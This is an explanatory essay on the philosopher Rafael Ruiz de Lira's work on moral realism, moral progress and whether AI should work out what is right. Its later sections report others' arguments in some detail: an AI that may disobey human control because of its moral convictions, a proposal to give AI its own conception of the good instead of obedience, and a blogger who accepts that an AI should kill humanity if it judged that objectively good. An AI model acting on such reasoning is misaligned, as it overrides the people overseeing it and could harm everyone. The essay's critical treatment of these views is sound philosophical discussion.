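# Rafael Ruiz de Lira on moral realism, moral progress and the values of AI

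## Who Rafael Ruiz de Lira is and what he has published

Rafael Ruiz de Lira is a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies moral progress: whether people and societies become morally better over time, what drives the change, and whether anyone can speed it up. He posts as "Rafael Ruiz" on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. His subject is relevant to advanced AI. If there are objective moral facts, a very capable AI system might discover them and perhaps act on them. If there are none, somebody has to decide what such a system should value, with nothing objective to check the decision against. Ruiz has written about moral facts and, more briefly, about AI, mostly without connecting the two.

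He studied the debate over moral truth before turning to moral progress. According to his LSE staff page, *Rafael Ruiz de Lira Manzano*, he wrote his first-degree thesis, at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, on moral epistemology (how anyone could know a moral truth) and metaethics (what moral claims are about, and whether any of them are true). The thesis covered the dispute between realists and anti-realists, constructivism (roughly, the view that moral truths are produced by human reasoning or agreement and do not exist before it), and evolutionary debunking arguments. Debunkers argue that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs because holding them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. They add that the beliefs would have helped just as much if they were false, so it would be remarkable luck if they were true.

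His master's thesis at King's College London was on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you do not know which moral theory is right. For example, someone who is 70 percent confident that eating meat is harmless and 30 percent confident that it is a grave wrong could act on the likelier view or give extra weight to the worse mistake. The thesis was about avoiding risk in such choices. According to his CV (Ruiz de Lira, 2025), he has a second master's degree, in political philosophy, from Pompeu Fabra University in Spain. He started his doctorate in September 2022 and expects to finish in 2026, and he lists metaethics and moral epistemology among his specialisms.

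### The terms

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. *Morality is Objective*, a June 2025 EA Forum post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, uses the example of a man who hits a baby with a hammer. Realists think this would be wrong even if he, the onlookers and his whole society approved. By contrast, the claim that ice cream is tasty can be true for one person and false for another without either being mistaken.

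Moral anti-realism denies this. *Morality is Objective* sorts its forms by how a moral claim could fail to be objectively true. The claim might be neither true nor false, because "torture is wrong" works more like the command "don't torture". It might be true only relative to somebody's attitudes, so that duelling really was acceptable in societies that honoured it and really is wrong in societies that despise it. Or it might be false. Error theorists think all moral claims are false, because they are meant to state facts that don't exist. An error theorist treats "slavery is wrong" roughly as an atheist treats "God forbids slavery", though she may still loathe slavery and campaign against it.

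In *PhD on Moral Progress* (2023), his first long Forum post, Ruiz briefly defines an anti-realist as someone who does not believe in mind-independent, "platonic" moral truths. This is a little loose, since some realists think moral facts are ordinary, non-platonic facts about things like suffering. But the definition is a parenthesis in a book review, so it would be unfair to read much into it.

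David Bourget and David Chalmers polled about 1,800 professional philosophers for the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 62 percent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Ruiz wants a theory of moral progress that anti-realists could accept too.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims they should pursue. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give useful advice and trains it on users' ratings, but the chatbot learns to flatter people because flattery gets good ratings. Alignment researchers try to solve this kind of problem. Everyone can agree on what this chatbot should have been doing. There may be no such agreement about an AI system that makes large decisions on behalf of many people, and then it starts to matter whether there is an objective answer to what the system should do.

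### Two posts and a trail of comments

Ruiz published the first post, "PhD on Moral Progress: Bibliography Review", on 10 December 2023. By then he had read more than 30 books and 100 articles on the subject, and he sorted the books into five tiers, from ones to read with notes down to ones to skip. He reasoned that he was free to be opinionated because GPT-4 could already write neutral summaries. He disclosed funding from a Forethought Foundation fellowship.

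Ruiz calls Allen Buchanan and Rachel Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) the standard work, but faults it for treating one kind of improvement, the "expanding circle", as if it were all of moral progress. The expanding circle is the philosopher Peter Singer's image of moral concern spreading from family and tribe to strangers, foreigners and animals. Ruiz also complains that Buchanan and Powell rely on psychology, especially empathy between groups, and neglect laws, customs and the welfare state. He gives Singer's own book on the expanding circle three stars out of five. He feels closest to Hanno Sauer, whose *Moral Teleology* (2023) argues that moral progress involves more than including more beings. Ruiz says he had reached the same conclusion independently.

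Ruiz opens the post by explaining that he wants a conception of moral progress, in the sense John Rawls used when he separated the concept of justice (giving people their due) from a conception of justice (a worked-out theory of what their due is). A definition interests him less because he thinks the correct one is trivial: a state of affairs improves morally. He would also like moral progress to be measurable, perhaps through an index that combines figures for income, inequality, democracy and peace. But he recognises that someone would have to decide how many points of democracy a point of peace is worth, which is a moral judgement that statistics can't settle.

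Ruiz de Lira calls himself "a boring utilitarian", meaning that he thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and says he has little to add to that debate. He likes big theories that bring many fields together, but narrow puzzles bore him, and he doubts that philosophers can solve them.

The post received 126 points, the Forum's tally of votes, and 26 comments. The Forum's staff curated it, meaning they selected it for extra attention, and the curator recommended it as a model for early-career researchers who want to share their work. In the comments under *PhD on Moral Progress*, one reader said that a ranked list was far more useful than a complete one. An economically minded reader thought, based on Ruiz's description, that the journalist Robert Wright had the link between wealth and zero-sum games (contests in which one side gains only what the other loses) backwards.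 Ruiz said he would rewrite the description. Another reader warned him that talk of moral progress had a history of serving colonial rule, and pointed to Tibetan Buddhism and the African idea of ubuntu as moral projects from outside the West. Ruiz replied that the colonial danger would be a main point of his next post. He said he was not convinced either way on whether impartiality and individual rights are Western values.

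The next post, "PhD on Moral Progress: Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions", came out on 8 February 2024. It is the more important of the two for understanding his views on moral truth, because he argues for his own positions instead of reviewing other people's books. He answers three kinds of sceptic about moral progress, including the error theorist, and predicts that AI systems will one day do much of the hard work in ethics. He also warns that people can use the language of progress to excuse conquest, and says that knowing what progress is doesn't entitle anyone to impose it.

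Ruiz calls the takes in the post preliminary and underdeveloped, and says he keeps some of them vague on purpose because another academic might publish them first. Towards the end, he explains why he is writing a book and finds it hard to write separate papers. He says that whatever he argues about moral progress, a critic can reject the whole topic by appealing to anti-realism or to doubts about moral knowledge, and that only a systematic treatment rules out that response.

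Readers paid this post much less attention. Stored copies show 44 points and nine comments, of which four are Ruiz's own, one is an automatic summary, and four are from readers. The readers' comments are about factory farming, Marxist history, and whether moral philosophy will ever matter much in practice. The reader who raised factory farming objected that growing human power also makes people more efficient oppressors, above all of animals. Ruiz mostly agreed, and added that technology has done more than ideology to drive both moral progress and regress. Nobody responded to his answer to the error theorist. The Forum's praise went to the reading list, and readers there have hardly tested his claims about moral truth.

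Ruiz had promised further instalments on the expanding circle, the causes of progress, measurement and policy. They do not seem to have appeared on the Forum as his own posts, and his later work came out elsewhere. Ruiz de Lira's *Moral Progress* (2024), an article for a general audience on LSE's website, describes how the idea was central to the Enlightenment, became an embarrassment, and is now finding defenders again. His first paper in a major journal appeared in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in July 2026. LSE's *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), a notice about the paper, describes its target as the view that moral progress consists mainly in extending concern to more beings. Ruiz grants that inclusion is part of progress but argues that the expanding circle is too coarse to be the dominant theory. He had made the same complaint about Buchanan and Powell in 2023.

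On 14 August 2026 another user, Vasco Grilo, copied to the Forum a summary of the paper that Ruiz had written for his own blog, The Moral Circle. In that summary, *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) says the paper is basically half of the second chapter of his thesis. Grilo's copy got 13 points.

Ruiz's other writing on these questions on the Forum is all in comments. His comments from 2023 and 2024 are mostly replies under his two posts. Those from 2026 are under other people's writing, and in the most substantial he asks whether society should aim for the best possible future or keep improving the present. Comments are weaker evidence than posts because people write them quickly, in answer to someone else's question, and rarely go back to correct them.

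### What he says about his own standing on AI

Ruiz has twice told readers not to treat him as an authority on AI, both times under the 2023 post. The first time, a reader had asked whether civilisation would be better equipped to handle alignment in a hundred years. The reader suggested that slowing AI down might lower the risk of a runaway system, but would also give malicious people longer to catch up and might change the odds that developers successfully align an AI system to bad moral values.

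Ruiz thought the question very important and offered his opinion "as a layman on AI". He agreed with the philosopher Toby Ord that safety research should advance faster relative to research that makes AI more capable. Technical alignment seemed to him to be the bottleneck, and he hoped developers would build GPT-4's successors slowly and carefully enough to use them on the problem. He thought runaway AI was a greater present risk than malicious actors, though he didn't know by how much. He said he could not compare those two risks with the others on the reader's list, which included the one closest to his own field, an aligned AI with bad values.

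Ruiz gave the second, blunter disclaimer to a reader who worked on AI safety and had invited him to study how to set up AI systems so that they keep improving morally instead of freezing today's values in place. He answered that AI was beyond the scope of his project and that he had no new insights about alignment to offer, though he mentions AI here and there when he discusses the future of progress. But he liked the idea of AI values that change over time the way cultures do, and hoped that social scientists or computer modellers would pursue it. In 2026 he made a similar point about longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), writing that most of them are philosophers with no special knowledge of how to align AI.

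These disclaimers are about the technical question of how to get a system to do what its makers intend, and do not obviously extend to his prediction about AI systems doing moral philosophy. That prediction is partly a claim about philosophy, and his training in the subject makes his view worth hearing.

Other people have argued directly about what moral realism would mean for alignment. Oesterheld (2018) argues in the LessWrong post *Moral realism and AI alignment* that even people who reject realism should want realists to pursue alignment research based on realism. Neither that argument nor the defence of realism in *Morality is Objective* is Ruiz's. Searches of LessWrong and the EA Forum found no post in which he reasons from moral realism to a goal for AI, so readers have to piece his view together from the two posts, the comments and the academic work.

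## Whether moral progress needs moral truth

Anyone who says the world has become morally better is comparing it with some standard. Realists think that standard has to hold whatever anyone thinks of it. If it doesn't, progress is just change that the survivors like. Most Europeans in 1700 accepted slavery, and most people now abhor it. That change was an improvement by our values but may have been a decline by theirs, and any generation that judges the past by its own values will conclude that things were moving in its direction. In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, Caroline Arruda (2017) grants that explaining moral progress seems to be a task for realists, but argues that constructivists have to explain it too.

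### The argument from history

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses the history of moral change as evidence that there are objective moral facts. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but illiberal views dominated most of history. Huemer cites estimates that between 10 and 30 percent of deaths in primitive societies were killings. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and slavery is now illegal everywhere.

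Huemer thinks that debunkers, who trace our moral beliefs to causes unconnected with moral truth, can't explain the spread of liberal values. Genes change far too slowly to account for Americans giving up segregation in the 1960s. Culture explains why a child in a liberal country grows up liberal, but not why so many cultures moved the same way on slavery, torture, war and votes for women. These changes also fit together, unlike the tenets of "schliberalism", an ideology Huemer made up, which holds that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is fine. He doesn't think reasoning alone can explain the changes either. Someone who extends her concern from her tribe to strangers must first accept that tribe makes no moral difference, and she can't get that premise from logic. Huemer thinks the changes happened because people can intuit some moral truths, though bias and custom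 often get in the way. He allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may count as knowledge.

In *PhD on Moral Progress*, Ruiz lists Huemer's paper and recommends reading Jeroen Hopster's 2020 anti-realist reply after it. Hopster accepts that there has been a broad liberal trend, although he thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests. He also agrees that genes don't explain recent values, and points out that leading anti-realists never said they did. His main objection is that the changes were not independent, so it is not a striking coincidence that they went in the same direction. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so opposing one encouraged people to oppose the other. Movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Countries copied, bargained with and coerced one another, and new technology changed many of them in similar ways.

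Hopster seems to have the stronger argument here. He admits that copying explains why the trends moved together but not why they moved towards liberalism. He explains the direction in other ways, including that shared moral norms help societies that need to cooperate on a global scale. A realist can still say that people were also seeing the truth. But if history would have looked much the same whether or not they were, it is weak evidence for realism. It isn't evidence against realism either, and we still need to know what "better" means.

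### Three sceptics and a conditional

Ruiz tries to defend moral progress without first settling whether there are moral truths. In *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions* he answers three kinds of sceptic. One of them, the liberal sceptic, agrees that a world with more respect for individual rights would be better, but doubts that our world has improved in this way. Ruiz thinks this sceptic has the facts wrong, and points to the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the decline of public torture. He adds that some liberal sceptics reject progress only because they think it must be steady, follow fixed laws or lead to a final state of history, none of which he believes.

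The illiberal sceptic is either a reactionary or a perfectionist, meaning someone who bases ethics and politics on an account of what is objectively good for people whether or not they want it. Ruiz objects that such views impose too much on people. He admits he hasn't written much about why they are wrong, and he relies on the fact that most English-speaking political philosophers influenced by Rawls reject them. This is his weakest answer, because knowing that Rawlsians disagree gives a perfectionist little reason to change her mind.

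Ruiz starts from the claim that moral progress is a less suspect notion than moral truth, both in what it assumes about the world and in how we could know about it. He then takes one kind of metaethical sceptic, the error theorist (the others are nihilists and extreme relativists), and asks what she cares about, even if only as a means to something else. She will probably say welfare, happiness, flourishing or what people are able to do with their lives. None of these is mysterious. A doctor, for example, can tell that a patient is in less pain without having a view on moral facts. So Ruiz argues that if the error theorist cares about human welfare, she should count an increase in welfare as moral progress.

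This does give an anti-realist a way to talk about progress. Suppose a town gets clean water and its children stop dying of cholera. An error theorist who cares about the children can call this progress, measure it and ask how to get more of it. But she can accept the conditional, and agree that welfare can rise, while still denying that any moral fact makes the rise an improvement. Ruiz says he wants to refute this sceptic, but he has only shown that she can join the discussion, which may be all that a theorist of progress needs from her.

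### Kitcher's headlights

Ruiz approves of a similar move in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021). Kitcher rejects what he calls the Discovery View, that moral progress consists in finding moral truths that already exist. He thinks moral inquiry can improve without any final truth to aim at, and that people make progress by bringing those they used to ignore into the moral conversation. He attributes the earlier neglect to a dominant ideology or to what he calls altruism failures, in which someone doesn't consider another person's position at all. In *PhD on Moral Progress*, Ruiz compares this kind of progress to driving with headlights, where you can see a bit further ahead without seeing the destination.

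Ruiz calls this "the right move" because it lets even an anti-realist talk about moral improvement. It also keeps the theory of moral progress distinct from ordinary moral philosophy. If progress were only a matter of finding moral truths and following them, a theory of it would have little to add, and Ruiz says his guiding principle is to avoid that reduction. Julia Hermann's *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019) also gives an account that doesn't presuppose realism. She thinks progress comes mainly from changes in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are in a position to know.

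Kitcher's account of moral progress only helps people who can tell better from worse. He can say that a moral conversation is better when it includes more people because including them repairs a failure of altruism, but a slaveholder might reply that he sees no failure. Animals can't take part in the conversation, so somebody has to decide how much they count. Ruiz's own criticisms of the book are different. He thinks Kitcher sticks to safe examples, namely slavery, women's suffrage and LGBT rights, and relies too much on empathy and too little on social change. He adds that all three commentators in the book pressed Kitcher on this and that Kitcher had no very compelling answer.

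### The person who wants more suffering

Ruiz acknowledges that his conditional doesn't rule out an error theorist who wants to increase suffering and calls the increase progress. He says in *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions* that he is "ok with letting that part of the debate go", and that anyone who thinks creating pain is morally good owes us an argument. That demand doesn't apply to this error theorist, who wants more suffering but doesn't think creating it is morally good, because she doesn't think anything is.

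A conditional standard can show that she is mistaken only if her aims conflict with each other or she has her facts wrong, for instance if she expects cruelty to make her happy and it won't. "If you want to get to Leeds, take the 9.15" is no criticism of someone who wants to stay at home. Realists think this limit is a serious defect. In *Morality is Objective*, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a person who wants to torture himself, gets no joy from it and knows all the relevant facts. An anti-realist, he says, can't call this person irrational.

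A commenter under that post replied that all reasons depend on what somebody wants. On his account, the wish to avoid unnecessary suffering is so deep in human psychology that the reasons it gives us feel unconditional. He thought this explained why almost everyone sees wanting more suffering as a mistake, without making it a mistake. His realist opponent asked whether the rules for forming beliefs also depend on our goals. If ignoring the evidence is unreasonable whatever you want, then at least one "should" is unconditional, and unconditional moral ones seem less strange.

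Ruiz can leave sadists unpersuaded, since we can stop a sadist without proving to him that he is wrong. But people who care most about purity or national greatness are much more common, and they can put that value into the conditional in place of welfare and get their own version of progress. Later in the same post, Ruiz writes that a theory of progress is probably incomplete if it can't count Nazi beliefs as morally bad. The conditional implies only that they were bad given a concern for human welfare. Some anti-realists will condemn the Nazis unconditionally, on the basis of their own values, and see no need for anything more, but an error theorist can't do that without saying something she believes is false.

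### Where this leaves his own view

Ruiz's utilitarianism fits the conditional fairly well. He thinks welfare is what matters, and the conditional keeps welfare as the standard of progress but drops the claim that this standard is the true one. A person can consistently live by utilitarian principles while believing that no fact makes them correct. The conditional fits less well with his wish for a theory of progress that stays neutral between moral theories, since a Kantian would not call it progress if a government raised total welfare by jailing a few innocent people.

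In his 2024 article for LSE, Ruiz de Lira suggests a test that suits this second aim better. If many plausible moral theories imply that we are committing an atrocity, we should urgently try to stop. Slavery is wrong on all of them, so we would still have reason to condemn it even if somebody refuted utilitarianism. But deciding which theories are plausible is partly a moral judgement.

Ruiz de Lira doesn't call himself a realist or an anti-realist in the two long Forum posts. In *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions* he describes rights as a concept that particular people developed, then adds that you could argue they discovered rights instead. In the 2024 article he says we don't know what the moral truth is, which sounds like realism, but he immediately offers "the better moral view" as an alternative. His student work leans towards anti-realism. According to his CV, his 2018 undergraduate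 thesis included a defence of constructivism. His later master's thesis in Barcelona used evidence from psychology and anthropology to support debunking arguments and the argument from moral disagreement. He may have changed his mind since then.

### Fifty-six billion animals

The hardest case for Ruiz is the factory-farming objection, which a reader, Arturo Macias, raised in the comments on *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions*. Macias began with humans, noting that the Europeans who produced the Glorious Revolution also had the means to run the transatlantic slave trade. He thought human progress was now undeniable, but that we are probably worse than ever once we count animals.

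Ruiz added the objection to his post, writing that humans kill 56 billion animals for food each year and that we may be doing more harm than good even at a discount of 1,000 to 1. At that discount, the animal deaths count for as much as 56 million human deaths, which is close to the number of people who die each year from all causes. Huemer cites a fall in Europe's murder rate from 35 to 3 per 100,000. Across a world of 8 billion people, a fall of that size would save about 2.6 million lives a year. That gain would outweigh the animal deaths only if an animal's death counted for less than about one 22,000th of a human's. The comparison leaves out other human gains, such as the fall in child deaths, but it also leaves out what the animals suffer before they die.

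Macias doubts that even birds are sentient, and most of the animals killed are chickens, so his own total would be much lower. He bases his argument on the farming of large vertebrates and says only that it has "perhaps" undone human progress. Ruiz concedes more than this cautious claim required, saying that he has no real counterargument and guesses that he agrees.

He qualifies this by distinguishing two kinds of progress. Moral progress in his narrow sense comes from deliberate moral thinking, as when philosophers work out the concept of rights. Social progress comes from things like wealth and technology, without moral intent. For example, growing prosperity might reduce violence without anyone trying to make people more peaceful. Ruiz says that people have always killed animals and that technology has hugely amplified the killing, so factory farming looks to him like social regress,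 not moral regress in the narrow sense.

This may be right about people's intentions, but it doesn't make the harm any smaller. It also conflicts with the conditional, which calls any rise in welfare moral progress. By his own distinction, the town with clean water has made social progress, not moral progress, unless moral reflection brought the water. In the 2024 article, Ruiz de Lira draws the distinction differently, defining social progress as improvement in well-being and moral progress as improvement in beliefs, intentions and behaviour. Killing 56 billion animals a year is behaviour, so under that definition it is harder to leave factory farming out when judging moral progress.

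The case also shows how much a judgment of progress depends on the standard put into the "if" of Ruiz's conditional. Ruiz mentions human welfare "or the welfare of all sentient beings" as things the error theorist probably cares about, as though it made little difference which. The last two centuries look like enormous progress by the first standard but may be a catastrophe by the second. A realist would say that one of these standards is the right one, whereas Ruiz's conditional gives no basis for choosing between them.

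### The paper on the expanding circle

In a July 2026 paper, Ruiz asks what kinds of change count as moral progress. In *My first paper is out!*, a summary that Vasco Grilo copied to the Forum, Ruiz (2026) says that talk of an expanding circle conflates the question of which beings count at all with the question of how much they count. He calls these the width and depth of the circle. Ruiz pictures Singer's view as a cylinder, because Singer gives equal weight to comparable interests. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy, which looks more like a cone, because beings further from the centre weigh less. Both shapes can contain the same beings. Women were rarely outside the circle as a rock is, and much of their progress was in gaining more weight within it. Ruiz thinks some beings have even had negative weight, such as enemy soldiers whose destruction people saw as good.

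His other objection, which he considers more devastating, is that much moral progress doesn't involve including more beings. Ruiz argues that shrinking the circle can be progress, for example by giving less weight to sacred objects or the interests of ancestors. He also counts it as progress that societies stopped condemning homosexuality, started condemning casual sexual harassment, developed better concepts of consent, and created institutions such as whistleblower protection, which make decent conduct reliable without requiring heroism. Singer's defenders could stretch the metaphor to cover all of this, but then "expanding the circle" would just be another name for moral progress.

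The summary doesn't mention moral realism, and nobody raised it in the comments on the Forum copy. Realists and anti-realists can both accept that the circle is too coarse a picture, since that is largely a point about how to describe moral views. But the examples of progress assume a standard. When Ruiz says that people can overextend their concern to things with no welfare or interests, he assumes that welfare and interests are what matter. A realist can treat that as a moral fact, and an anti-realist as a value she holds. But the longer Ruiz's list of improvements gets, the less likely it is that they will all count as progress on the condition "if you care about welfare". For example, someone might value a better understanding of consent even if it made nobody happier, and Ruiz would need a different condition for her.

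## Whether AI should work out what is right

Ruiz's claims on this subject, mostly from his February 2024 post and the comments under it, are about who will do moral philosophy in the future. He hasn't argued, as several others have in some form, that believing in moral facts gives us a reason to hope AI will turn out well. On this view, if slavery is wrong in the way that seven is prime, a system that reasons much better than we do might discover this, along with moral facts we have missed, and behave accordingly.

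### Intelligence and goals

The hope conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might be extremely good at engineering and deception, and it would use both to turn the world into paperclips.

A realist blogger on the EA Forum gives the thesis only about a 50 percent chance of being true. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, although he will hate the agony as much as anyone when it arrives. The blogger thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference. He argues that a fully rational AI would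 likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. An AI would need a lot of mathematics to take over the world, he says, and people don't discover mathematical truths by observation. He therefore sees no reason why an AI couldn't discover moral truths too.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that the paperclip AI would master human moral philosophy to deceive us better, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this could happen, but he doesn't think it's obvious that it would.

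The main reply is that knowing a moral fact need not make anyone act on it. A historian of duelling can know when honour required a challenge without feeling any urge to issue one. Philosophers who follow David Hume think that beliefs move us to act only when combined with a desire. If they are right, an AI could know that it ought not to kill people and still kill them, because it has no desire to do what it ought. People often act against their moral beliefs too. Ruiz mentions the person who thinks eating meat is immoral and keeps eating it, though he is distinguishing progress in beliefs from progress in behaviour and isn't talking about AI.

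The blogger answers that humans suffer from weakness of will and a fully rational AI wouldn't. But this counts good motives as part of rationality, and developers may not produce them by making a system better at mathematics and planning. A commenter argues that reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets of moral beliefs and no way to tell which is true. An AI that started with the wrong moral beliefs could therefore reason flawlessly and end up with a consistent but false morality. The blogger disagrees because he thinks reasoning also lets us grasp truths that our earlier beliefs didn't contain. Even if he is right, an AI might grasp moral truths without being motivated to act on them, so moral realism could be true and the paperclip AI still possible.

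He also accepts that if the AI discovers that killing us all would be objectively good, it should kill us.

### Aiming an AI at the good

If an AI won't become moral just by becoming clever, developers could try to make it want to be moral. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, an EA Forum post, suggests aligning AI with "the good" instead of with humans. Developers would try to make the system skilled at moral reflection and make practising it one of its core values. They would also give it a reasonable starting point, such as a large body of writing on what people care about. This might be easier than aligning a system with humans, since skill at moral reflection may be simpler than the full list of human values.

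The post's author finds the idea scary because it might not fail gracefully, and after a couple of years still hasn't decided whether it is a good one. A more cautious version keeps the AI under human control and gives it a moral education as a backup, so that if it ended up in charge anyway, it would have some chance of working out the right thing to do. But the moral education could weaken human control, since an AI with moral convictions might decide that they require it to disobey.

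*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) starts from the worry that an AI that obeys particular people would give them almost unchecked power, and points out that bad dictators have far outnumbered good ones. It proposes instead giving the AI its own conception of the good.

Someone still has to specify what "the good" means. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss telling an AI to follow whatever the true moral theory turns out to be. This is attractive because developers can leave the AI to work out the theory. The debunking arguments that Ruiz studied as a student challenge this approach. If evolution has given us deeply mistaken values, then our choice of this instruction is also suspect, because we used those values to make it.

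The AI might also come across the debunking arguments itself and drop some of the values its makers gave it. Dale and Saad point out that this could happen whether or not the arguments are sound. For example, some philosophers argue that evolution undermines our belief in strict moral rules more than our belief that we should produce good consequences. An AI that agreed might conclude that our reluctance to kill one person to save five is an evolutionary leftover. Dale and Saad favour a moral parliament, in which decisions are based on several moral theories and no single theory determines the outcome.

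Ruiz has some sympathy with that debunking argument. In *PhD on Moral Progress* he says that Joshua Greene and Peter Singer are broadly right that many rule-based moral judgements are gut reactions, and that utilitarian calculation is more rational. He admits he may be biased because he likes utilitarianism.

### One argument, used many times

Ruiz's prediction about AI starts from an unflattering view of what moral philosophers have done so far. He thinks the arguments for abolishing slavery, giving women the vote, caring about foreigners, protecting animals and caring about future generations all have the same simple structure:

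1. We should treat A and B equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. There is no morally relevant difference between A and B.
3. So we should treat A and B equally.

He jokes that he has just saved everyone over 200 years of social struggle. In his view, the struggle took so long because most people never seriously considered the position of slaves or women, and the people in power benefited from the status quo. When challenged, they passed off their prejudices as science. After Mary Wollstonecraft wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Thomas Taylor parodied it in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* by extending her case to animals, though many people now believe that animals do have rights.

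The hardest part of the argument is its second step. Applying it to chickens requires showing that their lack of language and long-term plans doesn't make their suffering matter less, which opponents dispute. For future generations, Ruiz compares being born in 2050 instead of 2000 to being born in another country. He would discount future people's interests only for uncertainty about what will happen. He calls this a very strong claim, and critics can reply that people in other countries already exist.

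The three steps also don't cover every kind of progress in his July 2026 LSE paper. For example, a society can come to understand consent better without discovering that two groups of people are alike.

### What AI ethicists would do

Ruiz expects that once people have made most of the easy moral gains, which he compares to low-hanging fruit, ethics will become so complicated that only AI systems, or teams of AIs and human ethicists, will be able to solve its problems. He imagines them going through a massive number of variations on a thought experiment in seconds and checking whether our judgements about the cases are consistent. They would also use reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

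Suppose you would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. An AI could invent thousands of cases in between and work out which detail changes your answer. It might find that you object to using someone as a means, or only that you dislike pushing people. You would then have to decide whether that detail ought to matter.

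When a commenter asked why moral philosophy should become more important, Ruiz de Lira said that newer problems seem to need a more systematic approach, but that he couldn't point to anything very concrete. One of his examples was infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good. In his LSE article five months later, he expected ethicists to have a pivotal role in finding agreement between moral theories, and mentioned AI only as a possible danger.

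Ruiz de Lira thinks many of the moral systems that AIs develop will seem ridiculous to us. Some will be ridiculous, but in other cases our intuitions and taboos may stop us from seeing an advance. His example is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, and another has 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Total welfare is 1 trillion in the first world and 2 trillion in the second. If a larger total is better, then the second world is better, and for any happy population, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

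Most people find the Repugnant Conclusion very hard to accept. Ranking populations by average welfare avoids it, but implies that you could improve a world full of people in agony by adding more people in slightly less agony, which is not much easier to accept. Ruiz, who leans towards total utilitarianism, says that the Repugnant Conclusion might be true or, if you are an anti-realist, might be the best decision in some sense.

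### Who separates the wheat from the chaff

Ruiz says the effort will then go into separating good moral theories from bad ones, but he isn't sure whether AIs or moral philosophers will do it. That uncertainty is the most important gap in his prediction. Suppose an AI recommends the world with 2 trillion people. If philosophers judge the recommendation, many will reject it because it seems absurd, but Ruiz has just warned that our sense of absurdity may be at fault. If a second AI judges it, we have to decide whether to trust that AI.

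Checking the AI's reasoning doesn't help much. We can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers often respond to a valid argument for something awful by rejecting one of the premises, and logic can't determine whether they should. Ruiz's conditional account of progress doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who cares about total welfare can use it to test the AI's answer against that aim, but people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion are usually disputing the aim.

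Ruiz de Lira's 2024 test, which looks for agreement among plausible moral theories, would be a more cautious way to handle this. A government that followed it would let an AI propose the Repugnant Conclusion but wouldn't act on it. But it would also ignore the AI when the AI was right and most existing theories were wrong, which is the case that makes AI ethicists seem worth having. Ruiz de Lira doesn't connect the test with his prediction.

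In a 2026 comment he mentions "AI moral decisionmakers" as one way society could improve its own moral psychology. This goes beyond having an AI help with thought experiments. He doesn't explain there what decisions these AIs would make or whether people could overrule them.

### Whether the hard problems matter

The examples of hard problems didn't satisfy the commenter who had asked for the argument. Ruiz had shown that moral philosophy was getting harder, but he also needed to show that solving these problems would matter for moral progress. Perhaps arguments as simple as the old ones will still be enough. Or perhaps wider changes in society will cause most moral progress, as Ruiz thinks they have in the past.

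Ruiz conceded the point "at least until this point of time". But he thinks societies may eventually make most of the easy social improvements, such as abolishing slavery and educating everyone, and philosophy will then be a better use of resources by comparison. He said the important problems might then include population ethics, our duties to wild animals and the moral status of digital beings. He agreed that solving them might not matter much if nobody acts on the answers, and guessed that people in 2100 might want to start on these problems.

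This is a reasonable guess, but it is much weaker than his claim that only AI will be able to solve ethical dilemmas. Factory farming continues even though the argument against it is simple, so plenty of easy moral progress seems to remain. The need for moral theory looks more urgent to people who want the best possible future. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) starts from the claim that we can't achieve that future without knowing what it looks like, so we need to solve ethics.

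Digital beings are probably Ruiz's best example, because people could create them in large numbers before anyone knows whether they can suffer. The three-step argument doesn't help until we know whether there is a relevant difference between them and us. In his 2026 paper, Ruiz suggests giving beings of uncertain status provisional protection before any large-scale harm occurs. This is a sensible precaution, and it doesn't require an AI to settle moral philosophy first.

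### Keeping values open to change

If our present values may be badly wrong, making them permanent would be dangerous. Value lock-in means fixing one set of values for a very long time, so that nobody can correct its mistakes. Ruiz points out that we wouldn't want to live under the racist and sexist values of our ancestors, and thinks we are probably committing atrocities that we haven't considered. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* makes the same point with the example of the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. AI makes the worry more serious because a powerful system could keep enforcing its makers' values long after they died.

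Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's advice to make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in of values. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate its values before committing to any.

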